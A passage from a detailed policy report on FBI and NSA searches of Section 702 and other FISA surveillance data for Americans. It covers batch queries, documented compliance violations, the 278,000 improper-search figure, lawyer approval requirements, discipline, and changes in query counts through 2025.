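| Campaign donors | more than 19,000 | 8 (met the standard) | 0.04 percent |

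About one in 2,400 terms in the donor batch was good, less than half the rate in the search of the invented company. More seriously, the batch included people the FBI could have ruled out. NSD could tell the eight donors apart from the others by their ties to foreign influence activities, so an analyst who looked for such ties first could have searched for only those eight. The FBI cannot do that at the company, where every employee looks the same. A batch theory limited to cases where the FBI cannot narrow the list any further would not justify the donor search. The simple version would, because eight good terms make the whole batch likely to succeed.

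Even the limited version leaves the 999 innocent employees exposed. The FBI might reply that most of their addresses will return nothing, so nobody will read their mail. The burden would then fall on employees who write to a surveillance target for ordinary reasons, perhaps because the target is a relative abroad or a business contact. A limiter that confined the search to one foreign handler's messages would protect most of them. But if the FBI knew who the handler was, it could search for the handler's own address, which needs no U.S. person query, and see which employee had been writing. So the batch is most useful when the FBI doesn't know the handler, which is also when a limiter helps least.

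The rules set no percentage for "reasonably likely". On a list of two suspects, each has a 50 percent chance, and few people would object to searching for both. On the government's list of 100, each has a 1 percent chance, which is hard to call likely in ordinary English. In the company case, the FBI would probably have to use travel records, access logs or interviews to shorten the list before it searched anyone's messages. That could cause delays in an urgent case.

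### The 2021 searches for victims of hackers

The largest batches are also the hardest for critics to argue against. In the first half of 2021, the FBI ran several very large batches because foreign hackers were trying to break into critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and power grids. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported in 2022 that these batches contained about 1.9 million search terms related to potential victims. They account for most of the rise in the FBI's count of U.S. person queries in 2021, from about 1.3 million to about 3.4 million.

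Defenders say these searches protect the Americans whose identifiers the FBI uses. If a utility's network address turns up in the hackers' intercepted traffic, the hackers may have broken in or be preparing to, and the FBI can warn the company. The company is not under suspicion and would presumably welcome the search. Justifying each of 1.9 million terms separately would take so long that the warnings would come too late.

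This argument is deliberately a strong one. Finding out what foreign hackers are attacking is plainly foreign intelligence work, unlike checking a list of protesters for anything suspicious. The FBI would also intrude less if it searched only the hackers' communications, because a hit would show what the hackers did to a company and probably reveal little of the company's private correspondence.

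But the query standard also requires specific facts that make a result likely, and whether the batch met that requirement depends largely on where the 1.9 million terms came from. If the FBI found them on a list that the hackers had compiled, every term had its own connection to a foreign target, and the FBI did not need to justify the searches as a group. The government's 2018 proposal would probably have treated many of these companies as being "in contact with" a target and exempted them from lawyer approval. If the FBI instead searched for every company in a threatened industry, the searches were categorical, and the amici's objection to the donor searches applies to them too. The public figures do not show which method the FBI used.

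The FBI might solve part of the problem by asking companies for consent before searching for their identifiers. That would be practical for a few hundred utilities but hardly for the owners of 1.9 million identifiers, and the FBI may not know whom to ask until it has run the search and learned who is at risk.

The benefit is just as hard to judge. The official count covers the terms the FBI ran, but not how many returned anything or how many owners received a warning. If 200,000 of the terms had appeared in the hackers' traffic, about 1 in 10 would have matched, a far higher rate than in any batch in the table. If only 2,000 had, the rate would be about 1 in 950, roughly the same as in the search for one foreign agent among 1,000 employees.

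## Search terms that did not meet the standard

The batch tool multiplied the FBI's mistakes, but those mistakes had several causes, and fixing one often left the others in place. The earliest well-documented case comes from a different programme, at the NSA, in which software compared records of Americans' calls with thousands of phone numbers that nobody had cleared.

### A daily comparison with uncleared numbers

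From May 2006 the FISC let the NSA collect call records in bulk from American phone companies. Nearly all the records concerned people not under investigation, so the court let analysts search the archive only with a phone number for which they had facts supporting a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to the terrorist groups covered by the order. The programme was separate from Section 702, but this condition served much the same purpose as the query standard.

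The NSA already had an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Once the programme began, software checked incoming call records against this list every day and flagged any match for staff. Analysts could go no further with a number unless it had passed the suspicion test, but a number could be added to the list without passing. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11 percent) had passed, according to a March order by Judge Reggie Walton of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009). The comparisons had by then been running for more than two and a half years.

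According to a Justice Department memorandum (2009), the problem surfaced after the department's lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009 at which the alert list came up. The department notified the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court six days later. In the court's *Order Regarding Preliminary Notice of Compliance Incident Dated January 15, 2009* (2009), Walton wrote of an apparent "flagrant violation" and asked why three NSA offices responsible for reviewing the programme, including the inspector general's, had missed it.

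The NSA answered that the order restricted access to "archived data", and that some of its staff had taken this to mean data already stored in certain databases, which would exclude records that had just arrived. Walton found this explanation hard to believe, because the NSA decided when and where to store the records and so could have avoided the limits by checking records before storing them there.

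In August 2006 the NSA reported to the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and, wrongly, that every foreign number on it had passed the test. It repeated a similar description in each report until December 2008. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the mistake. The agency later explained that the reviewers had unknowingly understood the report's terms differently, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

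How much harm the comparisons did is debatable, since the software only matched numbers and analysts could not pursue the unapproved ones. But without limits on searches, the court would not have allowed the NSA to collect records on people it had no reason to suspect. Walton concluded that these limits had "never functioned effectively".

The violations extended beyond the alert list. During five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the call records with 2,373 foreign numbers that had not met the standard, without knowing they were searching those records. The NSA changed its search tool so that analysts had to switch on access to them. One analyst failed to install the new version. Two others ran 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently after the change had taken full effect. The NSA's director then ordered an end-to-end review, which soon found a second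 automated tool that had been using unapproved numbers since May 2006.

The NSA blocked these routes in software on 20 February 2009 and told the court that no further remedy was necessary. Walton disagreed and barred the agency from searching the records for intelligence without the court's permission in each case, except in emergencies. The finished review, dated 19 August 2009, identified several serious breaches, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. By then the court was also requiring the NSA to report weekly on what it shared from the records with other agencies.

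### Forbidden searches of upstream data

A second NSA case falls under Section 702 itself. The agency gets some internet messages from service providers and intercepts others as they cross internet networks, which it calls "upstream" collection. Until 2017, upstream collection also took in messages "about" a target, which were messages between other people that mentioned the target's email address or another identifier. A person's messages could therefore end up in the database even if that person had never written to a target, and the NSA's rules prohibited analysts from searching upstream data for Americans.

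Analysts searched upstream data for Americans anyway, and more often than the court knew. The NSA's inspector general examined searches for Americans whom the government was already targeting under other parts of FISA. The analysts may have had a lawful interest in those people, but they still weren't allowed to search for them in upstream data. The inspector general found the problem "widespread at all periods of review", according to Lawfare. The published opinion redacts the number of analysts, searches and Americans involved.

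The government told the court about the full extent of the searches on 24 October 2016, two days before the deadline for the yearly approval. Judge Rosemary Collyer postponed her decision twice, to 28 April 2017, and faulted the government for an institutional "lack of candor". ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* (2017) describes the searches as inadvertent, but quotes the court's view that they raised "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue".

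To fix the problem, the NSA stopped collecting messages "about" targets and committed to deleting the vast majority of the upstream messages it held. Because these changes removed the riskiest material, the government also dropped the ban on searching upstream data for Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the new arrangement on 26 April 2017. This probably protected more people than another round of training would have. It is unknown whether analysts would have learned to obey the ban, because searches that broke the rules in 2016 could be lawful a year later.

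### Vetting people for anything suspicious

At the FBI, staff usually chose the search terms themselves, and many thought they were following the rules. Agents often vetted lists of people the FBI was about to deal with by searching intercepted messages for anything damaging about them. In the first half of 2020, the lists included at least 790 defense contractors with security clearances and a group of employees whom the FBI was thinking of recruiting as sources, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021). These particular searches ran on data collected under other parts of FISA, but the government had told the court that practically the same standard applied.

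Vetting seems sensible to an investigator because a background check is useful when nobody knows what it will find. An agent who thinks this way can write an honest explanation, act in good faith and still fail the query standard hundreds of times.

The FBI's written rules did little to correct this. Government lawyers had told the court that the standard had three parts, but the FBI's procedures did not set them out. The Section 702 procedures gave only the "reasonably likely" test. The procedures for data collected under other parts of FISA required staff, as far as reasonably feasible, to design searches to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

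FBI managers also defended searches that NSD's lawyers had judged improper. From at least late 2016 to early 2020, one part of the FBI regularly searched for the names or other identifiers of people who appeared in homicide reports, including victims, witnesses and next of kin. Some of these searches in November 2019 covered Section 702 data, but most covered other FISA data. The FBI argued that searching for homicide victims was reasonably likely to retrieve evidence of a crime simply because they were homicide victims, but a murder gives no reason to think that a foreign intelligence target discussed the victim.

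The FBI made a similar argument about the 133 people arrested during the protests of June 2020. It said that searching for them would probably produce evidence of a crime because they had been arrested. It also pointed to intelligence about a foreign-linked effort to spread a message about violence against African Americans, although the person who ran the searches had not relied on it. NSD rejected both arguments, and the court found the FBI's position no more supportable than its earlier defence of the 16,000-term batch of August 2019, in which NSD had accepted the searches for only seven people.

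In May 2020, FBI staff searched using variations of the names of two political activist groups involved in organised protests. NSD also found an improper search for a member of Congress and several for government employees. These findings led the Justice Department to direct the FBI in 2022 to require special approval for searches of sensitive names.

The court's 2021 order traced the failures to a disagreement inside the government, which was "of two minds" about the standard, while the FBI held to an "unreasonably lenient" reading of it. By then, the Justice Department's National Security Division had informally told the court that future violation notices would leave out any dissent by the FBI. But the dissents in earlier notices had shown the judge that the problem went beyond careless agents.

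The judge gave the government until November 2021 to put the standard in writing or explain why it could not. That month NSD, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued guidance with examples of proper and improper searches. Annual online training followed in 2022, and the government rewrote the procedures to spell out the standard. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that in the year to April 2025, NSD reviewed 9,089 searches that staff had labelled as U.S. person queries and found only 18 that failed because the user lacked sufficient facts. This is strong evidence that the misreading has become rare, at least among correctly labelled searches.

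### What the figure of 278,000 covers

The best-known number from these years, 278,000, became public in May 2023, when the government released the FISC's opinion of April 2022. Many news reports put it in their headlines, including Fox News' *FBI improperly used warrantless search powers 278,000 times*, which dated the misuse to 2021. People often mistake the figure for the number of Americans the FBI spied on in a year.

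The opinion discusses searches from June 2020 and from 2021, so the total may well cover more than one calendar year. It may also mix different kinds of data. The inspector general lists the search for protest arrestees among the Section 702 violations, but the court described it in its 2021 order as a search of information collected under other parts of FISA. Much of that information came from surveillance that a judge had approved person by person, so "warrantless" does not describe it well.

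The figure counts searches, not people or decisions. If it includes the searches on campaign donors and the searches for foreign influence in the Capitol breach, those two episodes account for about 15 percent of it. A search also does not mean that anyone read a message. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023), Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that nobody had accessed raw Section 702 information as a result of the Capitol searches.

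The number could also be too low, because NSD examined only a fraction of the FBI's searches. It shows that the FBI's failures were widespread, but not how many Americans had their messages read.

### Searches that staff did not mean to run

Some staff broke the standard without intending to search Section 702 data, because the FBI's systems included it in searches by default until 2021. The FBI had chosen this setting so that staff would not miss a warning of an attack. Staff ran many of the accidental searches in the Data Integration and Visualization System, which could search numerous FBI databases at once.

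The FBI reversed the setting in June 2021 in the multi-database system and in August in its main Section 702 database. It also added a reminder for users who had left out the Section 702 data, in case they had meant to include it. The FISC found that U.S. person queries fell steeply in the three months after the change, compared with a three-month period earlier that year. It called the new setting the "only apparent explanation" for the drop.

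The court may have slightly overstated the setting's effect. That same summer, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches, and it had run all of its huge batches for possible hacking victims in the first half of the year. Part of the drop could therefore reflect the end of an unusual few months. Still, FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that searches declined directly after the setting changed, and the inspector general credits the setting with eliminating most of the accidental violations.

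The FBI's switch could do little about agents who meant to search the data but misread the rules, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court pointed out in September 2021. In 2008, NSA analysts also kept making mistakes after the agency introduced a similar switch. In September 2023, the FBI removed access to FISA data from the multi-database system altogether.

A second default in the FBI's software classified every search as seeking foreign intelligence unless the user changed the setting. The classification mattered because, from 2018, the FBI needed a court order to read an American's messages after certain searches made only to investigate an ordinary crime. For March to May 2021, the FBI reported more than two million searches for Americans and presumed Americans, and said that none had been solely for evidence of a crime. Staff had originally recorded 14 searches that way, but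 the FBI reviewed and reclassified them all.

The court wrote that this report "strains credulity", given that the FBI is a police force as well as an intelligence agency. The default setting probably hid some criminal searches. The FBI's loose idea of foreign intelligence may have hidden others, since an agent who believed that almost any search might turn up foreign intelligence had no reason to change the setting. NSD witnesses say the 2024 ban on such searches has effectively ended these violations, but that judgment still depends partly on agents choosing the right purpose from the menu.

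### Americans labelled as foreigners

NSD found more than 60,000 mislabelled queries in 2021. Over 90 percent of them, or at least 54,000, were undermarks, which are searches for Americans that the FBI recorded as searches for non-Americans. Many came from large batch jobs, presumably because one wrong choice could mislabel every term on a list.

The opposite mistake, an overmark, labels a foreigner's identifier as an American's. It takes up the agent's time and inflates the official count of U.S. person queries, but gives the foreigner extra protection. Most of the mislabelled queries NSD found in 2022 and 2023 were overmarks. One would expect this if staff had become more careful, since an agent who is unsure does less harm by choosing the stricter label.

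An undermarked search can still have had a good reason, because the query standard also applies to searches for foreigners. In one case after the 2024 reforms, two FBI employees mislabelled 30 searches they had run to meet the government's duty to disclose evidence in criminal cases. All 30 met the standard and had a lawyer's approval. More often, the wrong label means that the search skips required checks. NSD's reviews of individual offices after the reforms found 64 undermarks, and in 57 the agent had not obtained the required approval.

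NSD found 66 undermarks in about 11,000 supposedly foreign searches from this period, or 0.6 percent. One employee who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of them. Without that person the rate would have been below 0.3 percent, so the average is a poor guide to how a typical agent behaves.

Even a low rate of mislabelling can matter if the number of foreign searches is large. Suppose the FBI ran a million searches labelled as foreign in a year and 0.6 percent were really for Americans. That would be 6,000 unrecognised searches, about two-thirds as many as the 9,089 labelled U.S. person queries that NSD reviewed in the first year under the new law. The real total could be far smaller, but auditing every correctly labelled search would not reveal it.

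### Reasons chosen from a menu

The rule that agents must write down why they are searching for an American went through several versions. The invented case of the Ohio engineer, who has exchanged emails with a foreign intelligence officer, shows what an auditor could have seen under each version.

| Period | When the agent had to give a reason | What the record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | Not required | No reason |
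| 2019 to autumn 2021 | Before reading the messages found | A menu choice, such as contact with a surveillance target |
| Autumn 2021 to September 2023 | Before reading the messages found | The agent's own account of the emails between the engineer and the officer |
| Since September 2023 | Before running the search | The same account, written before the agent knows what the search will return |

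In 2018 the court had suggested that an agent could often just finish a sentence saying that the search was reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence "because" of some fact. The FBI's menu let agents choose a category instead. Agents could also write their own explanation, but most used the menu. A choice such as "contact with a target" may be true, but it leaves out who the target is, how the FBI knows about the contact and why it matters. An auditor could not tell a careful search from a lazy one without asking the agent, who might no longer remember.

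The change to free text in autumn 2021 made agents supply the facts, but they could still search first. In 2023 the FBI began requiring the reason before the search, to stop work-arounds that had let some staff read messages without giving one. This should also make it harder for agents to fit their explanation to the results, although the inspector general gives only the work-arounds as the reason for the change.

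The share of reviewed searches that failed the query standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to under 1 percent in the year after April 2024. Requiring written reasons probably contributed to the decline, since an agent who has to write down the facts that justify a search may notice that there are none. The size of this effect is unknown because the FBI also changed its search settings, training and approval rules in the same period. The written reasons also made violations easier for auditors to find, which would have tended to raise the measured rate.

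Searches for U.S. persons that aren't marked as such still escape the rule, but one medium-sized FBI field office has closed this gap. Since June 2023 it has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, whatever the person's nationality. Staff there told the inspector general that the lawyers could handle the work and that agents valued having a record to protect them if somebody later questioned a search. Witnesses elsewhere feared a heavy burden on people who run dozens or hundreds of searches. The office's experience suggests that the burden may be manageable at its size, but a bigger office with more foreign searches might find it harder.

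## Approval by lawyers and supervisors before a search

An agent who has to write down a reason for a search still decides alone whether to run it. Between 2021 and 2024, the FBI and then Congress required agents to get approval from lawyers or supervisors for more and more kinds of searches.

### Who approves what

| Since | Searches | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Batches of 100 or more terms | An FBI lawyer |
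| March 2022 | Politicians, political organisations and the news media | The Deputy Director and a senior national security lawyer |
| March 2022 | Religious organisations and their leaders (and, until 2024, people with university links) | An FBI lawyer |
| September 2023 | All batches | An FBI lawyer |
| April 2024 | Every U.S. person query | By law a lawyer or supervisor; in practice a lawyer |

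The FBI adopted the first rule itself, and Justice Department leaders ordered the 2022 rules for sensitive searches. Congress added the last tier in the 2024 law, and the FBI applied it on the day the law took effect. Paul Abbate, then Deputy Director, emailed all staff, and the FBI's lawyers sent out an approval form. The FBI took several more months to add a prompt for the approver's name to its search software.

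The law allows supervisors to approve searches, so the FBI considered letting experienced supervisors approve routine ones. Several witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that this would relieve lawyers in busy field offices, while others said the lawyers already answered promptly. Dan Bongino, who became Deputy Director in March 2025, decided against the change for the time being. The inspector general wants the FBI to study the risks before it reconsiders, and to start with a pilot if it goes ahead. Witnesses also disagreed about which lawyers should approve searches. Field agents go to their own office's lawyers, but some witnesses preferred headquarters lawyers, who have more expertise and see searches from across the country. Headquarters said it lacked the staff to take this on.

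Congress also barred political appointees from approving sensitive searches or batches. Under the FBI's March 2024 rules, the Deputy Director or anyone more senior, including the Director, could approve a search for a politician or journalist. The bar now rules out the Director, who is the FBI's only political appointee according to its human resources division, but it still allows a Deputy Director from outside the bureau to approve these searches. Dan Bongino had not been a career FBI employee before he became Deputy Director, but the FBI gave him a career executive post through the process it had used for earlier deputies, so the law did not count him as political. The bar is therefore a weak guarantee that the approver is independent of the administration, although the inspector general found no violations of it.

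At the NSA, lawyers approve search terms rather than individual searches. An analyst must get an NSA lawyer to approve an American's email address before searching message contents for it, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). The official statistics count the address once, however often analysts use it. The Justice Department reviews every approval afterwards, and ODNI reviews a sample. The lawyer mainly decides whether the agency should be searching for this American at all, but the original reason may be out of date by the time an analyst uses the term again. An FBI approval covers a term together with its reason and any limiters, and it expires within 180 days, but the extra detail gives agents more ways to depart from it.

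### What still went wrong

In the year from 20 April 2024, FBI staff ran 9,089 searches that they labelled as U.S. person queries. NSD reviewed all of them and found that 127 broke a rule, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. The query standard itself accounted for 68 of the violations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General gives these causes:

| Problem | Searches | Failed the query standard? |
|---|---|---|
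| Agent mistyped the term | 37 | Yes |
| Agent left off a limiter or used too broad a term | 13 | Yes |
| Agent had too few facts | 18 | Yes |
| Agent had no lawyer's approval | 49 | No |
| Agent wrote an inadequate reason | 3 | No |
| Agent searched for news media without the Deputy Director's approval | 7 | No |

A typing error violates the standard because the agent has no facts about whoever the misspelled name or number belongs to. In 12 of the 13 cases in the second row, a lawyer had approved the search with limiters, but the agent ran it without them. So in 50 of the 68 failures, the agent apparently ran a different search from the one the lawyer had approved.

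These slips are possible because the approval form is separate from the search system, so the agent has to enter the term and set the limiters again. Software that copied them from the form would prevent most such errors. Without those 50 searches, the failure rate on the query standard would have been 0.2 percent instead of 0.7 percent. Several witnesses suggested building the form into the search system, but the FBI's main database is too old for that, and the FBI has no firm date for replacing it.

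A lawyer's approval should stop searches like the 18 that lacked enough facts to justify them. In most of them, the FBI could not connect the search term to the subject of an investigation, or the subject to a foreign power. If lawyers approved all 18, they let through about one unjustified search in every 500.

Of the 49 searches without a lawyer's approval, 23 took place in the first two months after the law changed, when staff were still learning the rule. The 49 appear to include two sensitive searches made under expired approvals. In the three cases with an inadequate written reason, the agents had relied on the exception for threats to life.

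The seven media searches had a different cause. An agent wrote on the approval form that the searches concerned the news media and needed the Deputy Director's approval. An FBI lawyer read the form and approved the searches without reminding the agent to get the Deputy Director's approval too. The agent never got it, and ran the searches without marking them as sensitive. A second reader was not enough to prevent the violation, even though the form stated the requirement.

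The 98.6 percent figure leaves out mislabelled and unlogged searches, and it gives a mistyped phone number the same weight as a search with no basis.

### Whether approval caused the improvement

The failure rate on the query standard fell from 9.4 percent in 2021 to 0.7 percent in the year after the 2024 law. Nearly three-quarters of that fall had happened by 2022, when only large batches and sensitive searches needed approval. In samples checked by the FBI's internal auditors, the share of searches that met the standard also rose, from 82 percent in the year to March 2021 to 96 percent between July 2021 and March 2022. The second sample was smaller, and both included searches of data collected under other parts of FISA. Between the two periods, the FBI had changed the default setting and started requiring approval for large batches.

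The yearly rates are also hard to compare. Before 2024, NSD usually sampled 20 to 30 field offices over short periods, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, so one employee's errors could distort the result. From December 2023 to May 2024, the rate of searches that broke any rule was 5.29 percent. Without one analyst who had misunderstood the procedures, it would have been 1.61 percent.

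The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to measure each reform's effect separately, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. It reported NSD's view that universal approval probably explains part of the improvement.

Its figures allow a rough test of that view, because searches for foreigners need no lawyer's approval. NSD reviewed 10,667 searches that staff had labelled as foreign and found problems with 149, of which 64 were searches for Americans with the wrong label. The other 85 were 0.8 percent of the searches reviewed, almost the same as the 0.7 percent of approved searches for Americans that failed the standard. One employee ran 43 of the 85 while looking for spam, which the rules now allow. Searches without a lawyer's approval therefore seem to have gone wrong no more often than searches with it.

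The comparison is imperfect. Staff don't have to write down their reasons when they search for foreigners, so auditors may miss some violations, and those searches are probably easier to justify. But the comparison suggests that by 2024 most agents already understood the standard and the lawyers had few bad requests left to catch.

The evidence for requiring approval for batches is stronger. NSD found tens of thousands of improper searches from batches run between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, when the FBI extended the approval requirement to all batches, NSD has found only a few. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, those generally arose because the lawyer and the agent misunderstood each other about the search's design.

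Part of that success could be due to how few batches the FBI ran. Lawyers approved 170 batch jobs in the year from March 2022, 45 in the next year and 23 in the year after that. The approval rule may have discouraged some batch jobs, but in September 2023 the FBI also removed FISA data from the multi-database system where staff had run large batches. The better evidence is from 2025, when the FBI ran 3,486 searches in batches, up from 673 the year before, and the old violations did not recur.

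### Whether approvers ever refuse

An approval rule does little if the approver agrees to everything. The evidence on refusals concerns only the sensitive searches that go to the Deputy Director. Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he read each request closely and considered whether the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. He sometimes sent requests back for narrowing, and he said he had turned down several, either because of "optics" or because the FBI had other ways to get the information. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. Neither gave details, and nobody can check their memories because the FBI records only the requests that the Deputy Director approves.

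The inspector general recommended that the FBI record every search request and its outcome. The FBI declined, arguing that only approved requests lead to searches, so tracking the others would use resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general answered that a spreadsheet in the Deputy Director's office would be enough and would help show whether the FBI applies its standards consistently.

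The inspector general has the better argument. A refused search intrudes on nobody, but a list of refusals would show overseers what the Deputy Director rejects and whether a successor applies a different standard. This became a practical question in 2025, when the FBI ran 839 sensitive searches, up from 227 the year before, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The FBI had not formally studied the increase, but thought operational need and growing familiarity with the rules explained it. That may be right, but the number would also rise if approvers had become easier to persuade, and without a record of refusals, overseers cannot tell whether that happened.

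A low refusal rate may mean that agents ask only when they have good grounds, because they know a lawyer will read the form, or it may mean that the lawyer approves almost anything. A later audit can help distinguish these cases, because a careless lawyer would approve many searches that lacked adequate facts. NSD found 18 such searches among 9,089, which suggests that most requests were sound.

The same test works less well for the Deputy Director's review. Abbate asked whether a search was necessary and how it would look, but neither question is part of the query standard. If a later Deputy Director stopped asking them, the compliance rate would stay the same.

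### Delay, discipline and "FISA jail"

Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that lawyers generally approve ordinary searches promptly. Approval of sensitive requests can take weeks or months. Some witnesses thought such delays reasonable for searches about politicians or journalists, since a careful approver may need more facts from the agent.

Agents also face discipline if a search breaks the rules. The FBI introduced its current system in June 2023, after members of Congress asked what had happened to employees who ran improper searches. The 2024 law required such a system, with zero tolerance for wilful misconduct, and the FBI extended it that July to people who approve improper searches. Suspected deliberate or reckless misuse, such as looking up a romantic interest, goes to the FBI's Inspection Division. For negligence, the consequences depend on how many incidents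 the employee has had in the previous 24 months:

- After the first, the employee loses access to FISA data until they have repeated their training and had individual sessions with an FBI lawyer.
- After the second, the employee must also watch NSD carry out a review, and needs a lawyer's approval for every search for between two weeks and a year.
- After the third, the employee loses access while a senior official decides whether to restore it. Anyone who gets it back goes on a performance improvement plan.

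Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six, less than 1 percent. Five of the six employees had failed to apply the query standard thoughtfully, for example by running searches that their training had described as unlikely to meet it. The sixth had labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a reason. All six lost access and had to retrain, and none had a second incident. The FBI referred one other employee to the Inspection Division on suspicion of deliberately avoiding approval for searches about members of the media.

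Some staff nevertheless call the consequences "FISA jail". The slow procedure may explain the fear better than the penalties do. The FBI can suspend an employee's access while it decides a case, and some employees waited several months for a decision. Part of the delay came from a backlog that built up when the FBI applied the new rules to older searches that reviewers had only just found to be improper. An agent who mistyped a name was very likely to be cleared but could still wait months to find out. The FBI has since created a faster track for people with three or fewer typing errors.

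Witnesses also described "audit fatigue", partly because two offices review the same searches after the lawyer has approved them. Many searches return nothing, so some agents reportedly decide they aren't worth the effort. ODNI points out that an empty result can still be useful, because it may show that an American who resembles a terrorism suspect is a different person and let investigators leave them alone.

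The evidence that fear or fatigue keeps agents from searching is second-hand. Several witnesses had heard colleagues express such worries, but no interviewee who runs searches said they were reluctant themselves. Agents may not want to tell an inspector general that they avoid part of their job. The worry may also have grown as colleagues repeated it.

### Why the FBI runs fewer searches

The yearly counts include each U.S. person search term once, however often staff used it:

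| Year to November | FBI search terms for Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | up 248 percent |
| 2022 | 119,383 | down 96 percent |
| 2023 | 57,094 | down 52 percent |
| 2024 | 5,518 | down 90 percent |
| 2025 | 7,413 | up 34 percent |

The 2021 figure is a poor starting point for measuring the fall because it includes 1.9 million terms for possible hacking victims. One employee ran those terms, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Without them, the total would be about a million, close to the previous year's. The fall from there to 119,383 is still steep, and the change in the default setting probably explains much of it.

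In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice (2026) argued that 2021 was an unusually bad year and should not be the basis for comparison, and that 5,518 warrantless searches remain a serious intrusion. She also prefers counts that include repeat searches, because she considers each search of the same person's messages a new intrusion. Counted that way, there were 204,090 searches in 2022.

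The dates do not fit well with universal approval as the cause of the 90 percent fall in search terms in 2024, because the pace of searching must have dropped by at least three-quarters before every search needed approval. The reporting year began in December 2023, more than four months before the approval requirement began on 20 April 2024. At their average 2023 pace, agents would have used about 22,000 terms by that date, but they used only 5,518 in the whole year.

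The 2023 changes fit the dates better. Between June and September, the FBI introduced the discipline rules, required written reasons before searches, extended the approval requirement to all batch jobs and removed FISA data from the multi-database system. The near-disappearance of batch jobs alone could account for much of the drop. Lawyers approved 62 batch jobs in the year to November 2023. If these averaged 500 terms each, they would have contributed 31,000 of that year's 57,094. The FBI could not give the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board the actual number.

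Goitein also doubts that the 2024 law caused the drop. Most of its reforms wrote existing FBI practice into statute, so she finds it "highly implausible" that the few new ones cut searches by more than 90 percent. She suggests that unlogged searches through the participants filter may explain part of the drop. This is possible but harder to support, because the filter had been in the FBI's database since 2014 and would have hidden searches in earlier years too. It could explain a sudden drop only if agents began using it much more, perhaps to avoid the paperwork.

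Officials disagree about whether the decline is good news. In April 2024 the FISC called it "striking" and said it showed that FBI searches had become less intrusive for Americans. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board agrees that the new rules are preventing unnecessary searches, but worries that agents are also avoiding lawful searches that could reveal a threat. Several FBI and NSD witnesses shared this concern, and both organisations have encouraged staff to run searches when they have good grounds. The inspector general's report identifies no threat that the FBI missed because agents avoided a lawful search. Such a miss would be hard to find because nobody records the searches that agents decide not to run, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied the causes of the decline.

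Other agencies' figures suggest that approval does not always discourage searching. The NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center together used 4,684 search terms for Americans in 2022 and 7,845 in 2024. The NSA accounted for most of the increase, even though its lawyers had to approve its terms for searching message contents. The comparison is imperfect because NSA analysts can reuse an approved term and had worked under such a system for years.

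Fewer searches may not always mean more privacy. The Justice Department told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board of anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff now read through the data by hand instead of searching it. Reading by hand can expose many other Americans' messages, does not require a lawyer's approval, and is not included in the yearly count of searches.

The rise to 7,413 terms in 2025 became public through an FBI letter to Congress, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The FBI gave no reason in the letter and declined to comment to The Record. One possible cause is that searches through the rebuilt participants filter now count. Another is the government's duty to disclose evidence to defendants in criminal cases. The 2024 law still allows searches for that purpose, and the FBI runs most of them as batches.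 Searches solely for evidence of a crime rose from 114 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, although the later figure includes repeats.

Batch searches rose by about 2,800 from 2024 to 2025, while search terms for Americans rose by only about 1,900. Some of the batch terms belonged to foreigners, and the two counts may treat repeats differently. But if most of the batch terms were for Americans, agents ran no more individual searches in 2025 than in 2024, and the rise in terms for Americans is not evidence that agents have become less reluctant to search.

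## Approval by a judge

An FBI lawyer who approves a search works for the agency that wants to run it. Many critics of Section 702 want a judge to decide instead. Judicial approval can mean the FISC's yearly approval of the programme, which covers only the agencies' rules, or an order for a single search, for which a judge considers the facts about one person before anyone reads that person's messages. In 2018 Congress required such orders for a narrow set of searches, but the FBI never sought one.

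### Approving the rules once a year

A court that approves a whole search programme can influence every search at once, which it could not do by refusing a single warrant. Judge Boasberg rejected the FBI's procedures in 2018, largely because of its improper batch searches, and this led to a rule requiring everyone at the FBI to write down their reasons for a search.

After its earlier refusal, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court kept renewing its approval despite continued violations. According to its September 2021 order, the court still saw "widespread violations" of the query standard in December 2019, but renewed its approval because the FBI was only starting to require written reasons. By November 2020 the violations looked more pervasive than the court had believed. It renewed again because most of them predated the FBI's new software and training, and the pandemic had kept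 auditors from checking the rest. The 2021 order called the problems "substantial and persistent" and warned that the court might be unable to approve the procedures if the problems continued. The court next approved the procedures in April 2022, in the opinion that disclosed the 278,000 improper searches.

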